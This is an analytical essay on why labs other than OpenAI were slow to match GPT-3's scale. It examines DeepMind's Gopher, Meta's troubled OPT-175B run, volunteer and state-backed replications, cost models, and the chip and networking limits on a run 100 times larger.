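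Google could also look for better methods instead, a priority Brin still defends. He told the Stanford audience that algorithms had advanced faster than scaling over the past decade, and called computing the "dessert" that follows the main course and the vegetables. Estimates by Ho and colleagues and by Epoch AI suggest the opposite, at least for language. Better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 2.8 a year, while the compute used in the largest runs grew by a factor of 4.2 a year. But the gap is small enough that preferring methods was not foolish, and Google researchers who were free to follow their own ideas had already developed the transformer.

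A reasonable manager at Brain could therefore have turned down a training run the size of GPT-3's in 2019, but turning down a much smaller test is harder to defend. A model of 20 or 30 billion parameters, trained on as many tokens as GPT-3, would have taken less than half of Meena's compute. If Shazeer had been wrong, Google would have lost about two weeks of one pod's time.

### DeepMind's other plans

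DeepMind was already willing to do large training runs. AlphaGo Zero used roughly as much compute as GPT-3, nearly three years earlier, and AlphaStar followed in 2019. DeepMind also does not seem to have divided its resources the way Brain did. 94040's *Google* quotes a former senior engineer who told *Wired* that Dean "let people do their thing" while Hassabis's group "felt like an army". If a credit market were the main reason Google missed GPT-3, we would expect DeepMind to have trained one.

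DeepMind was using its compute to train programs to play games. Its leaders expected intelligence to need several distinct components, including planning and learning from the results of one's own actions, and games were a good place to develop those. A program that only predicts text takes no actions and has no goal, so they thought a larger language model could supply at most one of the components. OpenAI's founders had also bet on games in 2017.

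GPT-3 changed DeepMind's plans quickly. OpenAI published its paper at the end of May 2020, and by late that year DeepMind was training Gopher, a dense transformer with 280 billion parameters. Gopher used the same number of training tokens and the same context length as GPT-3. Rae and colleagues write that earlier scaling studies had predicted gains from larger models and that GPT-3 had realised them. Gopher's training run took 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual rule, or 5.5 × 10^23 by the count in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, 1.6 to 1.7 times as much as GPT-3's.

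Half a year was enough partly because others had already solved most of the engineering problems. Gopher's parameters and the running averages needed to train them filled 2.5 tebibytes, while one TPU core has 16 gibibytes of memory. DeepMind's engineers split the layers as Nvidia's Megatron-LM does, divided the running averages among chips as in Microsoft's ZeRO, and recomputed intermediate results to save memory. These methods were enough within a pod, but training Gopher on one pod would have taken about 135 days at Meena's speed, so the team used several pods and connected them with pipeline parallelism.

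They also stored the parameters in 16-bit precision, without the usual 32-bit copy. To keep small updates from being lost, the software rounded up or down at random, with odds that made the result right on average. Rae and colleagues later found that this performed slightly worse than the usual method, the kind of problem a team discovers only by training at that size.

DeepMind also collected new text, 10.5 terabytes of web pages, books, news articles and computer code, and used only about an eighth of the tokens. The paper has 80 authors, including Hassabis and Oriol Vinyals, who had led the work on AlphaStar. Not all of them worked on the training run, since much of the paper is about testing the model, but DeepMind had clearly moved many people to language research.

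DeepMind published nothing about Gopher until December 2021, so outsiders thought it was a year and a half behind OpenAI, though the real gap was closer to seven months. The delay also meant that Lyzhov found no runs larger than GPT-3 in April 2021, although Gopher had already finished training. Including Gopher would have raised the record to about 2.5 times Lyzhov's figure for AlphaGo Zero, a little more than one doubling in three and a half years. That is still far short of the hundredfold jump over GPT-3 that OpenAI's old trend required. The slowdown was therefore real, but Gopher confirms that unpublished large runs, one of the suspected sources of error, did exist.

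Training Gopher did not entirely convince DeepMind that language models alone would lead to intelligence. Rae and colleagues call them "an ingredient towards intelligence". Gopher beat the best earlier language models on about 81 percent of the tasks where a comparison was possible, but reading comprehension and fact-checking gained the most from its size, while logic and mathematics gained less. Someone who had doubted that prediction alone would lead to reasoning could have found support in those results.

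Brain responded to GPT-3 more slowly than DeepMind did, although both had the same kind of chips and the same published evidence. In the autumn of 2020, Brain's researchers were training Switch Transformer with a quarter of GPT-3's compute. Google announced LaMDA, its first dense model comparable in size to GPT-3, in 2021 and published PaLM in 2022. Brain's way of sharing chips is a plausible reason for this delay, which happened during the period Luan saw firsthand. It doesn't explain well why Brain had not trained such a model before GPT-3, because DeepMind, which was centrally directed, had no large language model then either.

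DeepMind's managers found the chips and the people within months of seeing good evidence, which suggests that lack of knowledge had been the binding limit. But GPT-3 was also a direct competitor's success, and the wish not to fall behind OpenAI may have motivated them as much as anything they learned about language models.

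## Who had matched GPT-3 by early 2022, and what slowed the rest

From the end of May 2020, any laboratory could look up the number and width of GPT-3's layers, the learning rate and batch size OpenAI had used, and the model's scores on dozens of tests. Groups that built similar models afterwards knew that a model of that size would work, so something else must have delayed them. This makes them a natural experiment, but an imperfect one, because OpenAI did not release the software that split GPT-3 across its chips, and outsiders had no good public equivalent until Nvidia's engineers described theirs in April 2021. A manager could also know about GPT-3 and still not think a second one was worth the money.

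In 2022 Ben Cottier, who later led a study of training costs, searched for every language model comparable to GPT-3. Nine of the models he found came out between May 2021 and April 2022. DeepMind built Gopher and Chinchilla, Google built LaMDA and PaLM, and Microsoft and Nvidia built Megatron-Turing NLG. HyperCLOVA came from the South Korean internet company Naver, Jurassic-1 Jumbo from the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs, and Yuan 1.0 from the Chinese server maker Inspur. Baidu built ERNIE 3.0 Titan with Peng Cheng Laboratory, a research institute sponsored by the Chinese government.

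Unlike these nine projects, one at Meta, Facebook's owner, was an explicit attempt to reproduce GPT-3. Meta published far more about what went wrong than anyone else did.

### Five engineers and a thousand chips

Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with the same 96 layers, width and 175 billion parameters as GPT-3. Meta planned to train it on 300 billion tokens, as many as GPT-3. The training text came from existing public collections and held only about 180 billion tokens, so the model had to go through it about 1.7 times. By the usual estimate from parameters and tokens, its training compute was the same as GPT-3's.

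The paper has 19 authors, but only five engineers trained the model. This account comes from *Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022), which contains notes on Susan Zhang's description of the work at a December 2022 workshop. The engineers had about 1,000 GPUs for three months and calculated that the run needed 33 days of continuous training, which left about two months for everything else.

The engineers spent the first month on about ten false starts. They began with settings from another of their lab's models and gradually moved towards the ones OpenAI had published for GPT-3. A bug in the code that divided each layer among several chips made some early runs worthless, according to *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, course notes that draw on the project's 114-page logbook. The eleventh run was the first serious attempt at the full model, but the team abandoned it too. The finished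 model came from the twelfth run, which they stopped, changed and resumed many times.

Many of these changes were attempts to keep the training stable. The team stored most numbers in a 16-bit format that cannot represent very small values. To keep small gradients from being rounded to zero, the software multiplied them by a scale factor and later divided it out. When this factor fell towards zero, the model's error often rose sharply. The engineers then returned to an earlier checkpoint and continued with a lower learning rate. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, covers a much wider range of values, and Teague wrote in notes that failing to use it was an oversight.

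Smaller trial runs were a poor guide to these problems. A 66-billion-parameter model was even less stable than the 175-billion-parameter one. The team also had no time to test its choices one by one, so it settled most of them by argument. According to the abstract of a later talk by Zhang, in Fu (2023), *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*, such work looks "rather haphazard" because there is too little computing time to try every option.

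Copying GPT-3 still saved Meta a lot of computing. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) notes that research and experiments can take ten times as much computing as the final run. Zhang and colleagues estimated that OPT-175B took only about twice as much as its final run, including experiments, smaller models and downtime.

### How much computing Meta lost

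Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months. Each time, the engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. They replaced more than 100 servers in total, and from that number they estimate that the software also restarted the run automatically at least 70 times. Manual and automatic restarts together averaged about one every 13 or 14 hours. The run used 124 servers at a time, each with eight GPUs, so the number of replacements was close to the size of the whole cluster.

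The dates of the run and its total number of operations make it possible to estimate the loss. *OPT-175B*, an online reference page, collects them from Meta's files. Training began on 5 November 2021 and ended on 6 January 2022, which is 63 calendar days, though Zhang has given the length as 56. The run took 4.30 × 10^23 operations, and each chip reached up to 147 trillion per second. The time it should have taken is

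4.30 × 10^23 ÷ (992 chips × 1.47 × 10^14 per second) ≈ 2.95 million seconds ≈ 34 days

Some of Meta's documents give 1,024 chips instead of 992, which lowers the ideal time to the 33 days that the team expected.

| Chips | Ideal time | Share lost if the run took 56 days | Share lost if it took 63 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 992 | 34 days | 39% | 46% |
| 1,024 | 33 days | 41% | 48% |

Meta therefore lost between two fifths and nearly half of its computing. Idle chips account for only part of this. The team also discarded some work when it returned to an earlier checkpoint, and the figure overstates the loss because it is based on the chips' best speed, 147 trillion operations per second, rather than their average.

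The total of 4.30 × 10^23 is also about 37 percent higher than the 3.15 × 10^23 that the usual rule gives for a model of this size. It probably includes operations that the chips repeated to save memory, which add about a third. If only the 3.15 × 10^23 is counted, Meta's chips averaged 19 to 21 percent of their peak speed over the whole run, including downtime. OpenAI measured about the same percentage for GPT-3 on older chips, though its figure may not include downtime.

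According to the logbook, leaving the machines idle cost $2,500 an hour. At that rate, the ideal 33 days would have cost $2 million, the actual 56 to 63 days cost $3.4 to $3.8 million, and the full three months cost about $5.5 million.

Some of this loss came from inexperience. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, reports more than 40 interruptions in one two-week period of the OPT run, and 466 in 54 days for Llama 3, a later Meta model trained on 16,384 chips. Per chip, Llama 3's interruption rate was about a third of the rate of hardware restarts in the OPT run. By then Meta's engineers could recover so quickly that the cluster did useful work more than 90 percent of the time.

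### Why Meta took 23 months

Meta released OPT-175B about 23 months after OpenAI published GPT-3. About 16 of those months, or 70 percent, passed before the team got its cluster around October 2021. The team had the cluster for three months, and lost computing time accounted for about one month of the delay. After training ended in January 2022, Meta took another four months to test and release the model.

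Zhang and colleagues do not explain why Meta did not start sooner. Meta was already interested in large language models, and by the end of 2021 it had trained dense ones with up to 13 billion parameters and sparse ones with up to 1.1 trillion. A company of that size could afford the run, and a team of five turned out to be enough. Most likely, nobody at Meta with the authority to set aside a thousand chips for one dense model had done so until late 2021. If so, the binding limit by the usual definition was commitment, or knowledge if managers had doubted that a copy of GPT-3 was worth having.

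Meta's stated motive also took time to develop. Meta argued in its paper that outsiders could not properly study such models while a few companies kept them private, and this argument became stronger as more companies trained models without releasing them.

Waiting also had advantages. Meta used Nvidia's A100, which has two and a half times the peak speed of the V100 that OpenAI used, and it built on Nvidia's public software. Cottier estimated that OPT-175B's final run cost $1.7 million, a seventh of his $12 million estimate for GPT-3. His GPT-3 figure is at the top of the usual range, and the common estimate based on cloud rental prices is $4.6 million, a little under three times the cost of OPT-175B's run. The global chip shortage may also have lengthened the wait, and the logbook suggests that Meta rented its cluster from Microsoft's Azure.

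Whether Meta had matched GPT-3 is debatable. Without worked examples in the prompt, its OPT-175B model roughly equalled GPT-3 on 10 of 16 tasks, did worse on 3, and gave erratic results on the rest. It fell further behind when the prompt contained examples. Tsinghua University's paper *GLM-130B* implies that OPT-175B scored 1.5 percentage points below GPT-3 on a test of predicting a passage's last word. Cottier first counted OPT-175B as a successful replication of GPT-3. After readers told him that people who had used both models found OPT much worse, he wrote that he would probably not count it as one again.

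### Earlier models from China and South Korea

Some groups had fewer researchers than Meta but published models of similar size up to a year earlier. Huawei and Peng Cheng Laboratory presented PanGu-alpha in April 2021. Naver announced HyperCLOVA a month later, and Inspur published Yuan 1.0 that autumn.

| Model | Sponsor | Chips | Months after GPT-3 | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute relative to GPT-3 |
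| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PanGu-alpha | Huawei and a state-backed laboratory | 2,048 Huawei Ascend 910 | 11 | 200 billion | about 40 billion | under 0.2 |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | 1,024 Nvidia A100 | 12 | 82 billion | 150 billion | 0.23 |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | 2,128 GPUs | 16 | 245 billion | 180 billion | 0.84 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | 992 Nvidia A100 | 23 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.0 |

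The HyperCLOVA row describes the version for which Naver published detailed results. Its announcement was for a model of 204 billion parameters.

The earliest of these models used much less training compute than GPT-3. PanGu-alpha had more parameters than GPT-3 but was trained on about an eighth as much text, so its run used less compute than Google's run for the chatbot Meena 15 months earlier. Cottier did not include it among his nine models. Yuan 1.0's training compute was close to GPT-3's, but it came out around the time Meta was only starting its own effort.

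All three teams had between 1,000 and 2,200 fast chips in one cluster, and none of them got the chips through an ordinary research budget. Each sponsor also had its own reason to pay. GPT-3's training text was overwhelmingly English, which left room for a Korean or a Chinese model. Huawei and Inspur sell AI hardware, and a very large model is good advertising for it.

PanGu-alpha is the most informative of the three about hardware. Its developers used Huawei's Ascend processors and MindSpore programming framework instead of Nvidia's chips and software. An Ascend 910 has a peak speed of about 256 trillion operations per second. At 20 percent utilisation, 2,048 of them would have completed a run the size of GPT-3's in about five weeks, so the number of chips does not explain why PanGu-alpha's run was so short. The team may have been unable to keep the cluster for that long, or the new chips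 and software may have made a longer run too difficult.

### Groups that depended on donated computing

EleutherAI, a collective of volunteers who met online, set out to copy GPT-3 soon after it appeared. It had skilled, motivated programmers but almost no money. Google lent it TPUs through a free programme for researchers, but not enough for a model of that size. CoreWeave, a young cloud company, then provided GPUs for free because it wanted someone to test its hardware and wanted to learn what customers who train large models need. Sid Black, the project's largest contributor, told Cottier that EleutherAI paid nothing for computing.

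In February 2022, EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model trained on 96 A100s. Together the chips had 3.8 terabytes of memory, just enough to hold the 2.8 terabytes that training a model like GPT-3 requires before counting intermediate results. But even at the best speed Meta reached, and without a single failure, training such a model on 96 chips would have taken almost a year, and no donor had offered them for that long.

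EleutherAI would have benefited from more text as well as more compute. Cottier estimated that GPT-NeoX-20B took 9.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 30 percent of GPT-3's total. A model with Chinchilla's balance of parameters and text could have matched GPT-3 with a third to a half of GPT-3's compute, so EleutherAI was within a factor of two of the compute it needed. But it did not yet know to collect far more text, because DeepMind published the Chinchilla results a month after GPT-NeoX-20B came out. Cottier concluded at the end of 2022 that EleutherAI could by then have matched GPT-3 if it found enough text.

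BigScience, an open research workshop led by the start-up Hugging Face, had more generous sponsors. Two French research agencies gave it about 3 million euros' worth of time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. Between March and July 2022, it used 384 A100s there to train BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters that covers 46 languages. The dataset held 341 billion tokens, and according to *BLOOM* (2022), the team added 25 billion more by repeating text when the Chinchilla results appeared mid-run. The full run used about 1.2 times GPT-3's training compute.

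BLOOM came too late to match GPT-3 by early 2022, and it did not match GPT-3 in English. In Tsinghua University's comparison, it scored 8 percentage points lower on the last-word test, though a model that divides its training among 46 languages will naturally do less well in any one of them.

In engineering terms, however, BLOOM's training run compares well with Meta's OPT-175B run. It took 1.08 million chip-hours, against Meta's 1.3 to 1.5 million, and did more operations, so each chip-hour produced 1.5 to 1.7 times as much useful work. BLOOM's developers had one or two GPU failures a week, well below Meta's rate even after allowing for BLOOM's smaller cluster. They used bfloat16 and had about a year to prepare, compared with a month for Meta's team.

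BigScience comes closest in this period to a direct test of whether hardware was the binding limit. Its members, academics and a small company's engineers, could not have bought the computing they needed. Once a public body provided it, they trained a model of GPT-3's size with software that anyone could download. For groups like this, the shortage of chips and of money to rent them mattered more than a shortage of skill. EleutherAI fits this pattern, since the size of its model depended on the size of the donation.

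### Cottier's estimate of money against skill

Cottier tried to work out how much of each an outsider would need. He examined nine language models in detail, estimating the training compute, cost, team size and duration of each project, and interviewed some of the people involved. He then searched more widely for models published up to 1 September 2022 and found 13 he considered comparable to GPT-3.

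To compare money with skill, Cottier used a simple formula for a project's computing budget:

budget = C × K × D ÷ U

C, about 820,000 dollars, is what GPT-3's operations would cost on A100s rented at list price and running at peak speed. K is the project's total compute divided by the final run's, so it rises with every failed attempt. D is the fraction of the list price that the developer pays, and U is utilisation. Cottier gave example values for a leading laboratory and for a small team.

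| | K | D | U | Budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading laboratory with its own chips | 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 million dollars |
| Small team that rents chips for a year | 5 | 0.63 | 0.3 | 8.6 million dollars |

On these assumptions, the small team pays almost nine times as much. Renting chips instead of owning them raises the cost by a factor of 2.1. Inexperience raises it by another factor of 4.2, because beginners make more mistakes and use the chips less efficiently than the best engineers.

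Cottier concluded that with 10 million dollars for computing (90 percent interval 3 to 30 million), about four people could have produced a model like GPT-3 by May 2022. They would have needed a combined two years of full-time experience with billion-parameter models. With 2 million dollars, only a leading laboratory that had already trained a very similar model could have done so. He was 70 percent confident that these statements were roughly accurate.

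No team of four has tested the estimate. Cottier based it mainly on EleutherAI, whose model was a ninth of GPT-3's size, and he acknowledged that utilisation does not rise with experience as steadily as his formula implies. Meta's project is a partial check. Its cost of 5.5 million dollars for three months falls between his two cases, as one would expect from a capable team's first attempt. The estimate also assumes the chips and public software of 2022. In 2020 the same team would have paid considerably more per operation and had to write much of the software itself.

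Cottier thought the largest obstacle to building a model like GPT-3 was getting access to computing, and the second was acquiring the expertise to make a very large training run work. He thought the ability to invent new methods mattered less. He also stressed the help developers got from donated computing, free software such as Nvidia's Megatron-LM, and the excitement that followed when people began to post GPT-3's output online.

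He was 85 percent confident that every publicly known model of this kind came from an AI company with more than 10 million dollars, or from a collaboration that included one, and this is his main evidence for the ranking. But these companies also employ most of the people who know how to train large models, so a shortage of expertise would explain the pattern nearly as well. Cottier gave expertise a large role in his own forecast. Based only on the lower cost after Chinchilla, he expected about 100 more organisations to build such a model by August 2024, but he cut that to 20 to allow for the shortage of skilled people. BigScience and EleutherAI are better support for his ranking, because their people stayed much the same while their supply of chips changed.

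The ranking concerns organisations that wanted such a model and could not get one. For the richest laboratories, Cottier instead emphasised how much attention each gave to scaling up language models. He thought OpenAI had given it the most, DeepMind less and Google the least, and they built such models in that order. His best guess was that GPT-3 brought forward the work at both DeepMind and Google by six months, with an interval of 1 to 18 months.

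He also combined three estimates of when the field would have expected a model of GPT-3's size. The average trend in training compute implied June 2022, 25 months after GPT-3 appeared. A line ten times above that average, where the larger runs of the period tended to lie, implied July 2020. A researcher who had trained large models suggested that GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories toward models of this size about a year early. He weighted these estimates at 30, 50 and 20 percent, which put GPT-3 11 months ahead of expectations. The result depends heavily on the weights, since the estimates range from 2 months to 25. If it is roughly right, OpenAI's willingness to spend put it about a year ahead, which is close to the time the first public rivals took to appear.

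### What ordinary AI researchers said they lacked

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), a survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers asked AI researchers in the United States whether computing power limited their work. Their list included about 27,000 people who had published in leading journals and conferences and about 3,900 people in industry. They received 410 complete and 123 partial responses in the spring and summer of 2022. Of those who completed the survey, two thirds worked at universities and 29 percent in industry.

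Ninety percent of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant project of the past five years, against 52 percent for large amounts of computing and 51 percent for unique data. If their current project's budget doubled, 52 percent would first hire researchers or engineers, and only about a fifth would first buy computing. Respondents had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of computing, and 43 percent had never rejected one for lack of computing.

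University researchers did not report using fewer GPU-hours than industry researchers, and they were not significantly more worried about future access. Gelles and colleagues concluded that talent constrained most researchers more than computing did.

These answers have several weaknesses as evidence of what limited the largest runs. One is that hardly anyone in the sample worked at that scale. So few people chose the survey's highest category, more than 500,000 GPU-hours, that Gelles and colleagues merged it with the one below, which started at 50,000. By comparison, Meta's final run took at least 1.3 million GPU-hours, and GPT-3 took 3.6 million on slower chips.

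Researchers also choose projects they can carry out. One respondent would have liked more computing but was "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". A researcher who never considers training a model like GPT-3 won't report rejecting the idea for lack of chips. The question about a doubled budget has a similar problem, because a university group that went from 50,000 to 100,000 dollars still couldn't afford a 5-million-dollar run and would sensibly hire a student instead.

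Respondents can also rate skilled people as important without being short of them, because nearly every project depends on skilled people, whether or not one more would make it larger. And most respondents need the skills of a good researcher in their field, while Meta needed people who could find a faulty server or a bug in the code that splits a layer across chips.

The survey respondents who used the most computing worried most about getting enough of it, especially at universities, and were more likely to have changed their plans for lack of it. This may be partly because people who believe in large experiments choose to run them. But it is consistent with what happened to EleutherAI, and Gelles and colleagues write that computing constrains work on large general-purpose models, work that only a small minority of AI researchers do.

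## The run 100 times larger than GPT-3 that nobody attempted before 2022

None of the groups that copied GPT-3 tried to go far beyond it. In July 2020, two months after OpenAI's paper, Andy Jones predicted in *Are we in an AI overhang?* that GPT-3 would prompt projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies, with timelines "measured in months". By the end of 2021, the largest finished run was Megatron-Turing NLG, which used about three times GPT-3's training compute. Jones had also gone through the possible limits on such a project and put numbers on most of them, so we can check which ones would have stopped it.

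### The limits on Jones's list

At 100 times GPT-3's estimated cost of $5 million, the run would have cost $500 million. Jones thought a company could plausibly spend $1 billion or more, about 1 percent of what Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent each year on research and capital equipment. Waymo, Google's driverless-car sister company, was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology that Jones considered much further from market. The comparison is only partly fair, because Waymo's investors knew what the product would be, while nobody could yet say what people would pay to use a much larger GPT-3 for.

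Computing might also have been much cheaper than GPT-3's price implied. Jones started with a V100 that costs $10,000, performs 30 trillion operations per second and loses all its value in a year, which gives about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day. A gaming card with a claimed 125 trillion operations per second cost only $1,000, which gives about $25 per petaflop/s-day. At that rate, GPT-3 would have cost around $91,000. Jones suspected that other bottlenecks made this price unreachable, since otherwise someone would have trained a GPT-3 much sooner. This suspicion was correct, because large runs reach only a fraction of peak speed, and gaming cards have too little memory and no fast links between servers.

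The scaling law was a more serious worry because OpenAI's researchers expected it to fail at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days, and a run 100 times larger than GPT-3 takes 364,000. Jones guessed that the limit came from the short, 1,024-token passages in their experiments. Gwern replied that GPT-3 used passages twice as long and was still on the curve, so the break probably lay further out. Neither identified the main reason for the predicted break, which was the mistaken advice to add very little text as models grow. But in 2020 the available evidence did not cover a run of this size.

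Jones did not expect text to run out. By Jones's rule, the text a run needs grows with the square root of its training compute, so even a run 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 would need about 10 trillion tokens. The world's 130 million books contain more words than that. By Chinchilla's rule, a run only 100 times larger than GPT-3 would need 10 trillion tokens. That is about four times as much text as DeepMind had collected for Gopher, and most laboratories had far less than DeepMind. Collecting the rest would have taken work, and most books were not available in a form that laboratories could download. A developer who followed the advice of 2020 would have needed only about a trillion tokens for this run but would have trained a worse model.

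Jones worried less about the cost of using the finished model. By Jones's rough estimate, GPT-3 produced about 500 pages per dollar, so at 1,000 times the cost a page would still be 2 dollars. This overstates the cost, because the cost of a page depends on the number of parameters, which grows more slowly than training compute. For the hundredfold run, a page would have cost about 6 cents if the model were sized by OpenAI's rule and less than 1 cent if it were sized by Chinchilla's.

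Competition was the last item. Unlike a drug company, which can patent the result of expensive research, an AI developer cannot stop others from training a similar model. If several companies built one, competition might eliminate the profit, and a manager who foresaw this would hesitate to spend a billion dollars. Jones doubted that this would matter while there was so much human work for the models to take over. What happened after GPT-3 suggests the worry was more reasonable than Jones thought. Within two years about ten groups had models of roughly its size, and Meta's final training run probably cost less than half as much as OpenAI's at comparable prices. A company that waited lost little and could learn from others whether the investment was worthwhile.

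### Chips and price

Two limits remain, the supply of chips and the difficulty of connecting them, and both depend on how many chips the run would have needed. The best chip on sale was Nvidia's A100, which came out in May 2020 and has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. A utilisation of 40 percent was ambitious but realistic. In early 2021 Nvidia's engineers measured 163 trillion operations per second on each A100 while training very large models. That is 52 percent of peak, or 39 percent without the operations that the chips repeated to save memory. For a run of 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds, the calculation is

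3.14 × 10^25 ÷ (3.12 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10^6) ≈ 32,400 chips

The run would have taken about 70 million chip-hours, the price of which varies by a factor of more than ten. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a paper from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that shares its title with OpenAI's 2018 post, gives Google's rental prices for the A100, the V100 and the TPU. The lowest estimate below applies the 70 percent discount that Ben Cottier assumed for a leading laboratory. The purchase price is based on Nvidia's own eight-A100 server, which cost $199,000 at launch.

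| How the developer gets the chips | Million dollars |
| --- | --- |
| Rents A100s at 30% of list price | 62 |
| Rents A100s at list price | 205 |
| Rents Google's third-generation TPUs at list price, also at 40% utilisation | 410 |
| Buys the A100s in complete servers | 810 |
| Rents V100s at list price, at the speed OpenAI measured for GPT-3 | 880 |

In 2021 Lyzhov estimated that a run this size would cost $0.2 to $1.5 billion, reasoning that GPT-3 had cost $5 to $12 million and that accelerators had not vastly improved. But an A100 with good software did about five times as much useful work as a V100 had done for GPT-3, so the cost for anyone who could rent was closer to the low end of that range. A company that had to buy the whole cluster needed about $800 million upfront, about 4 percent of what Google, Amazon or Microsoft spent on capital equipment in a year, but it could use the machines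 for other work afterwards.

Nobody had a cluster nearly that large. At 20 percent utilisation for the V100s and 40 percent for the others, the hundredfold run would have taken the biggest known training machines more than a year:

| Machine | Chips | Time for the hundredfold run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's cluster for OpenAI, 2020 | 10,000 V100s | 4.1 years |
| Nvidia's Selene, used for Megatron-Turing NLG, 2021 | 4,480 A100s | 1.8 years |
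| The two TPU pods behind Google's PaLM, 2022 | 6,144 fourth-generation TPUs | 1.5 years |
| The cluster in the example | 32,400 A100s | 90 days |

A run of this size would have required a new machine. Microsoft had needed six months to design and deploy a system with 10,000 GPUs, and engineers would have had to design a network for three times as many. Electricity would not have been an obstacle, since the 4,050 Nvidia servers required would draw at most about 26 megawatts, an ordinary load for a large data centre.

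### Nvidia's sales and the chip shortage

Jones assumed that 500 V100s could train GPT-3 in a year, which is close to the 405 chip-years it took. At 10,000 dollars each, the chips would have cost 5 million dollars, which Jones put at about 1 percent of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres. The share was closer to 0.4 percent, because Nvidia reported 1.14 billion dollars of these sales for the quarter that ended in April 2020. Jones concluded that several companies attempting a run 100 times larger at once could use up the supply, and this still holds with the corrected share. One company's order would have cost 500 million dollars, or 44 percent of that quarter's sales, and orders from three companies would have exceeded the total.

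The figures are slightly different for the A100. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was 6.7 billion dollars in the fiscal year that roughly matches 2020 and 10.6 billion in the next. An 800-million-dollar order would have been 12 percent of the first year's revenue or 8 percent of the second's, so a single customer that ordered early could probably have had its chips within a year. But two such orders for delivery in the same quarter of late 2020 would have equalled over four fifths of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for that quarter.

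By then there was a global chip shortage. Susquehanna, a financial firm that tracks the market, put the average wait for a chip order at about six months by the end of 2021, roughly twice as long as before the shortage. Lohn and Musser describe stalled car factories, delayed PlayStations and graphics cards selling at two or three times their retail price. They expected the shortage to push up the price of computing.

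But most of this evidence concerns other chips. The graphics cards with inflated prices were mainly consumer models, which cryptocurrency miners also wanted. Samsung made Nvidia's consumer chips of that generation, while the Taiwanese company TSMC made the A100. Lohn and Musser themselves found that cloud GPU rental prices had not changed for years, although list prices would be slow to reflect a shortage. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew by 58 percent in the worst year of the shortage, so supply was expanding. The shortage would probably have delayed a very large order by some months, but there is no good evidence that it would have prevented one.

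Lohn and Musser's estimate of the supply is far too high. They started from about 75 million Nvidia GPUs sold per year and assumed that data centres bought 37 percent of them, because data centres provided 37 percent of Nvidia's revenue. Adding other makers' chips gave them about 35 million accelerators a year. They admit in a footnote that this is probably an overestimate, since data-centre chips cost more than gaming cards. If Nvidia had sold 28 million chips to data centres for 10.6 billion dollars, each would have cost about 380 dollars. At 10,000 dollars each, the same revenue would have bought about a million. The hundredfold run would then have taken around 3 percent of a year's supply, rather than the 0.1 percent that Lohn and Musser's figure implies.

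### The case for physical and financial limits

The paper by Lohn and Musser is the most careful argument from the period that the fast growth in training runs, which OpenAI had reported in 2018, would soon hit hard limits. On that trend, the largest run at the end of 2021 would have used just over a million petaflop/s-days, about 275 times as much computing as GPT-3, and cost more than 450 million dollars. By October 2022 a run would have cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, a 3.5-billion-dollar laser laboratory, and by June 2026 more than US GDP. Even if chips became cheaper, so that a dollar bought twice as much computing every four years, the last of these dates would come only five months later.

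This is a convincing case against the trend continuing, but it does not rule out a single run 100 times larger than GPT-3. Lohn and Musser estimated the cost of one, for an imagined "GPT-4" with 100 times as many parameters, long before the real model of that name. It would have needed at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days, or 7,600 A100s for a year, and would have cost about 200 million dollars, nearly the same as the list-price estimate above. They described even a 2-billion-dollar model as well within the means of a nation state. On their figures, cost could stop the growth from continuing for long after 2021, but it could not explain why no one had yet attempted a run of that size.

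Their stronger objection was the traffic between processors, which they called arguably the main obstacle to larger models. They reported that some experts doubted whether engineers could divide transformers much further across processors. Their example was Megatron-Turing NLG, the largest language-model run of 2021, which used a few thousand GPUs at most. The hundredfold run would have needed about ten times as many.

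The difficulty of a run 100 times larger than GPT-3 would have depended on the size of the model. Scaling up from GPT-3 by OpenAI's rule gives a model with about 5 trillion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. At 16 bytes per parameter, one copy would have filled about 1,000 A100s, even with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Chinchilla's rule gives about 510 billion parameters, slightly fewer than Megatron-Turing NLG. Microsoft and Nvidia already had software that could train a model of that size in 2021, but they would have needed to run about 115 copies in parallel instead of the ten or so they had run.

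That creates a problem of its own. Megatron-Turing NLG averaged its corrections over about 1,920 passages, which leaves 17 for each of 115 copies. With the layers spread over 35 servers, as in the real run, the servers would be busy only

17 ÷ (17 + 35 − 1) ≈ 33% of the time

To keep the chips busy 90 percent of the time, each copy of the model would need about 300 passages, so the full batch would contain around 70 million tokens, compared with 3.2 million for GPT-3. With 10 trillion tokens of text, batches of this size allow about 140,000 updates to the model, more than GPT-3 received, but with one trillion they allow only about 14,000. The mistaken advice of 2020 therefore made a very large cluster harder to use and the model harder to fit into memory. Engineers had ways to reduce the idle time, but no one had tried them on anything like 32,000 chips.

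Jones was unsure whether networking was "a very sensible constraint or a very dumb one", and thought that researchers could probably design algorithms to get around it but that testing them might take longer than a few months. A commenter asked whether engineers might have to train a model with 100 billion parameters before they could learn to train one with a trillion.

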